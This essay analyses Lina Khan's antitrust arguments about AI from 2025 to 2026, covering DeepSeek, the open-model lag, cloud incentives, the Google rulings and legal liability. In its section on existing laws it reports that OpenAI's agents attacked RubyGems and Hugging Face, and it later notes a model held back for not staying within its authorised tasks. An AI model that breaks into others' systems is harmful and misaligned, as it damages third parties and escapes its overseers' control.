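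But ITIF attributes the giants' spending to their "intense competition with each other", citing Google's haste to match Microsoft. That supports having several large companies that fear one another, but it gives no reason to let them buy their rivals, which is what Khan most wanted to prevent. ITIF concluded that DeepSeek "does not vindicate or discredit antitrust policies", a more cautious position than Khan's or Jamison's.

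China's experience supports the case for size less clearly than ITIF suggests. Brookings' *DeepSeek is not a good reason for Big Tech to become more powerful* (2025) notes that Beijing had picked Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba as its AI champions and supported them with cash and helpful policies. DeepSeek was not among them. This is the best argument anyone on Khan's side drew from DeepSeek, because it compares companies within one country's market, where one without official favour outdid those that had it.

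### Who agreed with her

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, wrote that Brookings article. It first appeared in TIME on 30 January 2025, according to Brookings, or on 31 January, according to the Harvard Kennedy School's listing of Wheeler (2025). Both dates are too early for it to be a response to Khan's essay, though it is sometimes taken for one. Wheeler quotes an earlier statement by Khan about choosing "competition over national champions". Brookings discloses that Google, Meta and Microsoft are among its donors, and Wheeler was arguing against their interests.

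Wheeler also offers a possible motive, which Khan's account of the Transformer lacked. He cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google's engineers had built a chatbot more than two years before ChatGPT and that managers held it back. One theory, he writes, is that a chatbot that gave direct answers threatened Google's income from search. That would be an example of the replacement effect, though this is a theory about the managers' motives and not their own testimony.

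The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights counted Khan's essay among the "calmer, more constructive observations" on DeepSeek. It paired her with Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist at Princeton, without mentioning how much the two differ. Tufekci had written that America "can't re-establish its dominance" in advanced AI because the technology and expertise have already spread around the world. If she is right, neither competition at home nor protection will keep the country ahead.

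The economist Paul Krugman, who had seventeen more months of evidence, was more enthusiastic. In *Lina Khan on AI and More*, an interview recorded on 14 July, Krugman (2026) called the essay "so prescient" that he had remembered it as dating from late 2025. He was impressed that American companies worried about their AI bills had begun turning to Chinese models. Khan told him that DeepSeek had been a "wake-up call" about letting the giants set the direction of innovation. Her point about direction is better than the claim in her essay, because companies can compete hard and still all pursue the same expensive approach.

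### The gap in late 2026

Khan warned that American companies were "at risk of being surpassed" by foreign ones. This has not happened at the top of the market. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a score a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier.

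Raschka also calculated how far behind each open-weight model was on the day its developer released the weights:

| Model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was therefore about half as far behind the leaders as R1 had been. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that when Moonshot first offered the model to customers in October, it scored above the current Google and OpenAI models on a different Artificial Analysis index and below only one of Anthropic's. Open models look worse on other measures. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones,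 whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

These results fit Khan's theory in some respects. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the three American leaders in Willison's comparison, began as outsiders. Amazon, which she said had stopped inventing, makes the best American open-weight model, but that model trails Moonshot's by about three months. However, the third leader is Google, despite the bureaucracy and self-protection she attributed to it.

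American companies now use Chinese models a great deal but spend little on them. OpenRouter is a service that lets developers switch between many companies' models. In *Cheap and Capable*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Xu Chao reported that Chinese models handled 4.5% of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter in the first half of 2025 and as much as 46% in one week of 2026. Later in July, Wallstreetcn put the share at about 58%. OpenRouter's users are probably more sensitive to price than most developers, since the service makes it easy to shop around.

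Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm invested in Anthropic, commissioned a broader survey of 400 American corporate decision-makers in September 2026. Guancha reported in *Chinese AI Gets 89% of US Companies' Open-Model Bill* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi took 61% of spending on open models, DeepSeek 15% and Meta's Llama 7%. Alibaba's Qwen took 3%, so the favoured giant again did worse than younger companies, although Alibaba has also invested heavily in Moonshot.

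But open models accounted for only 4% of these companies' spending on models, according to Phoenix's *89% of US Companies' Open-Source AI Spending Goes to Chinese Models* (2026), so Chinese developers received between 3% and 4% of the total. Low prices explain much of the difference between use and spending. Guancha reports an average price of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones.

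Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with 25 employees, had been paying more for AI than for its staff. In June 2026 it switched from Claude to a DeepSeek model and cut the cost of running its service by about 95%, Phoenix reported. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, made two Chinese models the default for its engineers and nearly halved its AI spending.

Krugman thought companies like these bore out Khan's warning. They do show that Chinese developers have taken over the cheap end of the American market, a shift that was hardly visible in February 2025. But Anthropic, which lost Lindy's business, is one of the newcomers. Xu reports that OpenAI and Anthropic kept raising the prices of their best models while customers were leaving for cheaper ones. Companies can do that when they have too few rivals, or when demand in a competitive market exceeds the supply of computing.

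## Khan's later arguments about AI companies, 2025 and 2026

When Krugman asked Khan in July 2026 to revisit her essay, she repeated most of it. She was a little more careful about Boeing, saying that a lack of competition "probably played a role" in its low investment and that its internal culture had changed too. She also added an argument about why American companies in particular might neglect cheap models.

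### Cloud companies and inefficient models

Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing power through their cloud businesses, and AI developers depend heavily on it. The three also own AI models or have invested in companies that make them. An efficient model needs less computing for each task, so the cloud company earns less from each task. Khan asked whether companies in this position have "the right incentives" to want efficient models, and thought DeepSeek had exposed the conflict. Krugman restated her question as a claim that they have "no incentive" to help models use less computing, and she agreed. *AI poses a new antitrust problem*, a comment article in the Financial Times, makes the same argument just as strongly.

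Whether the conflict is real depends on how much of the developer the cloud company owns. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a task needs computing that costs the cloud company $4 to provide, and the developer pays $6 for it. A better design then halves the computing, which saves the developer $3 and cuts the cloud company's profit on the task from $2 to $1. If the cloud company owns a quarter of the developer, its share of the saving is 75 cents, so it still loses 25 cents. If it owns the whole developer, it gains $2, because its cost of providing the computing falls from $4 to $2.

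The conflict is therefore strongest where a cloud company has influence over a developer but owns only a small part of it. It is weaker at Google, which Khan groups with the others, because an inefficient model costs Google money each time Search gives a free answer.

The example also assumes that customers run the same number of tasks as before. If cheaper models lead them to run more than twice as many, the cloud company earns more. If other customers are waiting for machines, it can also rent them the spare capacity. In either case, it has no reason to resist efficiency.

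The cloud company must also be able to influence how developers design their models. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for their computing and compete with each other, so waste is expensive for them. In January 2025, just before Khan stepped down as chair, FTC staff reported that some investment deals required developers to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud. A developer that has promised to buy a fixed amount of computing saves no money by using less, although it can use the spare capacity for other work.

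Khan offered no case in which an investor had steered a developer away from efficiency. Contracts, internal messages or testimony could reveal one. A less direct test would compare how much computing developers with and without a cloud company behind them need to reach the same performance. Comparing DeepSeek with OpenAI wouldn't isolate the effect of cloud backing, because DeepSeek was also short of chips. Alibaba would be a fairer comparison, since it sells cloud computing and develops models under the same export controls as DeepSeek. If Khan is right, Alibaba's models should need more computing than DeepSeek's to reach the same performance.

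### Control of one layer and the next

Khan also told Krugman how a monopoly in one layer of the AI stack could spread to others. One company may come to control a layer, especially where there are network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it. That company can then favour its own products in the next layer or make rivals pay more for what they need. The traditional protection is common carriage, a duty to serve all customers on equal terms. SIEPR's *FTC's Lina Khan warns Big Tech over AI* records a similar worry she voiced at Stanford as FTC chair, about companies that control cloud computing and processors. In 2026 she went further and questioned whether a company that controls a bottleneck should also operate in layers that could be competitive. She granted that owning several layers can have benefits, and she did not demand that companies separate them.

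*AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), published by the Minnesota Law Review, disputes a common fear among antimonopoly scholars that a single company may naturally prevail in AI. This objection is hard to apply to Khan. She complained to Krugman that technology companies themselves call monopoly inevitable so that the government will treat them as national champions. Her argument also requires only one real bottleneck somewhere in the AI stack.

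But she did not show where that bottleneck was in 2026. She recalled complaints the FTC had heard about Nvidia and the cloud companies, without saying whether they were justified. When Krugman asked whether monopoly had already made the American AI sector sloppy, she talked instead about new openings for competition, particularly from open models.

She was more specific about distribution. She said that most people reach AI through products that Google, Apple or Microsoft own, and that Google had raised its share of some AI markets by using Chrome and Search to promote its own services, but she gave no figures. Google also had some of the best models by then, which would have raised its share anyway. One could separate the two causes by comparing how often people use Google's AI where it is the default with how often they use it where they have to look for it.

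Khan's example of news publishers is better. Google search used to send readers to other websites, but now its AI summaries often answer their questions on Google's own page. Publishers lose the visits that pay for the reporting the summaries draw on. A publisher can hardly leave Google's search results in protest, so Google can get material for its AI on terms a start-up couldn't.

Khan also worried about AI's effect on industries that are already concentrated. Plaintiffs in housing and agriculture lawsuits accuse companies of using algorithms to fix prices, and she expected better tools to make such collusion easier and more precise.

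### The Google rulings

Khan told Krugman that courts had found Google to be a monopolist "three times over". She was presumably counting a 2023 jury verdict on its Android app store and rulings by two federal judges, Amit Mehta on search in August 2024 and Leonie Brinkema on advertising technology in April 2025.

Mehta's decision on remedies, in September 2025, bears most directly on AI. The Justice Department had asked him to make Google sell Chrome, and he refused because Google had not used Chrome to impose the restraints he had found illegal. He also let Google keep paying Apple and others to feature its search engine, partly because he thought the new AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than almost any search company had been for decades. He was wary of handicapping Google in such a competitive field. But he banned exclusive distribution contracts, including those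 for Google's AI app Gemini, and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals.

Mehta saw AI companies as a check on Google's power in search, while Khan thinks Google is using that power to win customers for its AI. Both could be right. Mehta's order limits what Google can demand of companies such as Apple, but it leaves Google free to promote Gemini inside Chrome, which Khan complained about.

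Tom Wheeler, who had argued against national champions in January 2025, later wrote two pieces with Bill Baer, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division. *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era* (Wheeler and Baer, 2025) called for a forward-looking policy on AI competition. A year later, *Too little, too late* (Baer and Wheeler, 2026) argued that enforcement after the fact cannot keep up with technology markets. The search case supports their argument, since the government sued in October 2020 and waited almost five years for a remedy, by which time a new technology had changed the market. Such delays are a problem for Khan, whose essay relied on such suits to keep markets open.

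### Political favour

Krugman also asked Khan whether the government might ban a better Chinese model on security grounds, or write contracts and rules to favour large companies that help the president. She called this "a huge concern", saying that the biggest companies could use their access to the White House to get rules that disadvantage start-ups. She did not name a rule that had already disadvantaged them.

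By October 2026 the FTC had begun investigating AI companies for possible deception and harm to consumers. In a 4 October interview (ABC News, *'This Week' Transcript 10-4-26*, 2026), Khan guessed that the reports of these investigations reflected an effort to keep political leverage over the companies. Because the FTC's chair had said President Trump alone decides what the agency does, she doubted that executives who dined at the White House would receive a "credible subpoena" the next morning.

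This theory is hard to test because almost anything the administration does will fit it, with leniency counted as favour and an investigation as leverage. Later that month the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The subpoenas went further than Khan had expected, but only a serious lawsuit or settlement would prove her wrong.

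### Using the laws that already exist

Public alarm about AI rose sharply in September 2026. A former Anthropic researcher had warned that AI could kill everyone within a few years. Newspapers also reported that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked the software service RubyGems and later the model-sharing company Hugging Face. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) described the mood as mass panic and asked why nobody was using existing laws.

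Khan made the same point on X on 13 September. *A Reminder From Lina Khan* (Wright, 2026) reports that she wrote that law enforcers could already charge companies "and their CEOs" over dangerous, unvetted or defective products. The article also wrongly places an FTC inquiry into AI companions in her tenure; the agency opened it in September 2025, under her successor, Andrew Ferguson. Khan followed the post with an op-ed headlined *There Are Plenty of Laws on the Books to Check the A.I. Giants*, which she discussed on NPR on 1 October (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, 2026, *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI*).

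That week AI executives had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, which Trump called "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Khan replied on 4 October that self-regulation by big technology companies was "a proven failure". She said that social media companies had promised to police themselves a decade earlier, and that Meta had concealed evidence that its products harmed children.

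She listed the laws that prosecutors and injured parties could use instead. Under product liability law, a manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product, often without proof that it was careless. Tort law more generally lets people sue over wrongs such as negligence, and public nuisance law covers conduct that harms the wider community. Khan also mentioned consumer protection and cybersecurity law.

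Her interviewer, George Stephanopoulos, pointed out that AI companies do not intend their agents to go rogue. American hacking law punishes people who break into computers on purpose. If an agent chose both the target and the method, prosecutors may find nobody who had the required intent.

Khan answered that if agents repeatedly do something dangerous and the company keeps developing them in the same way without full safeguards, this raises "very serious questions" of liability. This is a good argument for negligence, much as the owner of a dog that has already bitten someone has less excuse if it bites again. The argument depends on what the company knew, which is why she wanted investigations first. IANS's *AI self-policing proven failure* (2026) reports that she thought specific executives might be liable as well.

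Her other analogies are weaker. She recalled FTC cases against companies with poor cybersecurity, but the usual complaint is that a company failed to keep intruders out, whereas a developer's agent that breaks into someone else's server is itself the intruder. Product liability is uncertain too, because courts often reject such claims when the only loss is financial, and a hacked company may have no other loss to show.

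Courts can adapt old laws. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* cites recent American decisions that applied product liability rules to social media companies for designs that harm children. These decisions avoided Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post, but they came many years after the products. The article also cites Khan's view that AI has no exemption, and it asks Congress to affirm that AI companies are responsible for their products, which Congress would have little reason to do if the law were already clear.

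Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham who has worked for New York's attorney general, defended a position like Khan's in an interview with Marcus (2026), *Can companies like OpenAI keep getting away with what they are doing?* She pointed out that prosecutors start investigating when they see signs of a crime, before they have all the evidence. That is a fair reply to the view that nothing can happen until Congress acts, but investigators may still find that no current law applies.

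Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, see a drawback in relying on laws written for other industries. They compare this to hasty software patches, which make every later change harder, and they want Congress to create a new expert agency. Khan disagrees with them less than her op-ed's title suggests, because she also wants new laws and told ABC that "Congress needs to legislate". She compared AI with railroads, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power. The government approves new drugs and reactors before companies may sell or run them, while the laws on her list mostly apply after something has gone wrong. Those laws are therefore only a stopgap if AI is as dangerous as her comparison implies.

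### FTC v. Keppel and dangerous competition

Khan's most inventive suggestion in the September post draws on a 1934 Supreme Court case about penny candy. R. F. Keppel & Bro. sold candy to children in packages where a few wrappers hid a coin, so each purchase was a small gamble. Manufacturers who thought it wrong to tempt children this way lost sales to those who did it. The FTC ordered Keppel to stop, and the Court upheld the order, holding that a method of competition can be unfair without being criminal if rivals must either lose business or adopt a practice they are "under a powerful moral compulsion not to adopt".

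Khan, as quoted by Wright, would apply this to AI companies that behave dangerously while "aware that doing so may compel rivals to do the same". Suppose a company releases an agent without adequate safeguards and wins customers by being first. A more careful competitor must then rush its own release or lose business. On Khan's reading, the FTC could act against the first company without showing that it had a monopoly or had made an agreement with a rival.

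AI executives have supplied some of the evidence for such a case. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had just published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down. A company that wants to slow down but fears losing customers is in much the same position as the scrupulous candy makers.

Defining the forbidden practice is harder. The Court warned in *Keppel* that the FTC Act does not let the agency censor businessmen's morals or merely protect companies from troublesome competition. The practice in that case, hiding coins in candy, was distinct and resembled gambling, which the law had long condemned, and candy makers could easily do without it. Releasing a model quickly is not wrong in itself, so the FTC would need a narrower target, such as selling agents that the developer knows will break into other people's systems.

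The ban on unfair methods of competition also carries no criminal penalties, so Khan's threat to charge chief executives must depend on other laws. Ferguson seems unlikely to try her theory. He told lawmakers in April that the FTC would use its powers against deceptive AI claims and fraud but should not be an overarching regulator of AI, according to Koenig (2026), in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*.

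In her 2025 essay, Khan concluded that the United States would stay ahead by "promoting competition at home" (quoted in AlterNet's *'Canary in the coal mine'*). Under *Keppel*, competition makes companies take risks. The two positions can be compatible, because a rule against a dangerous shortcut leaves companies free to compete on quality and price and keeps careful companies from losing business to reckless ones. This argument also better justifies the essay's warning against weaker testing of models, a warning that had little to do with helping new companies enter the market.

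Her explanations of the danger are harder to reconcile. On ABC she blamed the harms of social media on the "unchecked domination" of large companies, which suggests that more competition should make companies safer. But if rivalry makes them careless, more competition will make matters worse unless somebody enforces a common standard.

The second explanation fits AI in 2026 better. OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attacks, was one of the outsiders Khan had credited with seeing what Google missed. An outsider that is eager to launch what an incumbent holds back may also launch too soon. Khan's two positions are therefore compatible only if the government enforces safety rules while encouraging new companies to enter, though such rules may burden start-ups most. The rules would also be harder to enforce against Chinese developers whose models anyone can download, so they might reduce the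 American lead that Khan's essay was meant to protect.

### The request for an antitrust exemption

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Without an exemption, competitors who agree to limit what they develop risk breaking antitrust law. Wimbish and Dayen read Amodei's earlier essay as suggesting that the biggest developers should be free to coordinate. They called the companies' plans "cartelization" and suspected that the companies wanted to slow down more because of heavy spending than safety.

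Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner who served with Khan, wrote on the day of her post that any attempt to avoid antitrust law deserved "deep skepticism" given the industry's economics and the threat its leaders faced from open models. He called the warnings of human extinction a "hyperbolic strawman" that served to justify a cartel. Two days later Ferguson, a Trump appointee, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse" and proposed their own structure for safety talks. Khan's statement that AI has no exemption described existing law, and does not show whether she would want Congress to create one.

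Bedoya's point about open models can also be used against his suspicion. A slowdown among the leading American companies would give Chinese developers time to catch up, and many American customers have already shown that they will switch. An agreement would therefore work poorly as a cartel unless it came with restrictions on open models. If the companies also asked for those restrictions, Bedoya's suspicion would be much more plausible.

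The best argument for an exemption is that a careful company loses business if it slows down alone, a problem Khan herself uses *Keppel* to describe. A binding government rule would solve the same problem without an exemption and would cover companies that refused to join an agreement, but Congress could take years to pass one.

Companies can also pause on their own. IANS reports that OpenAI held back its latest model because the model did not meet the company's standards for staying within its authorised tasks. But a company gives up much less by delaying one release than by slowing down for a long time, and if it expects its rivals to carry on, it has good reason to keep such pauses short.
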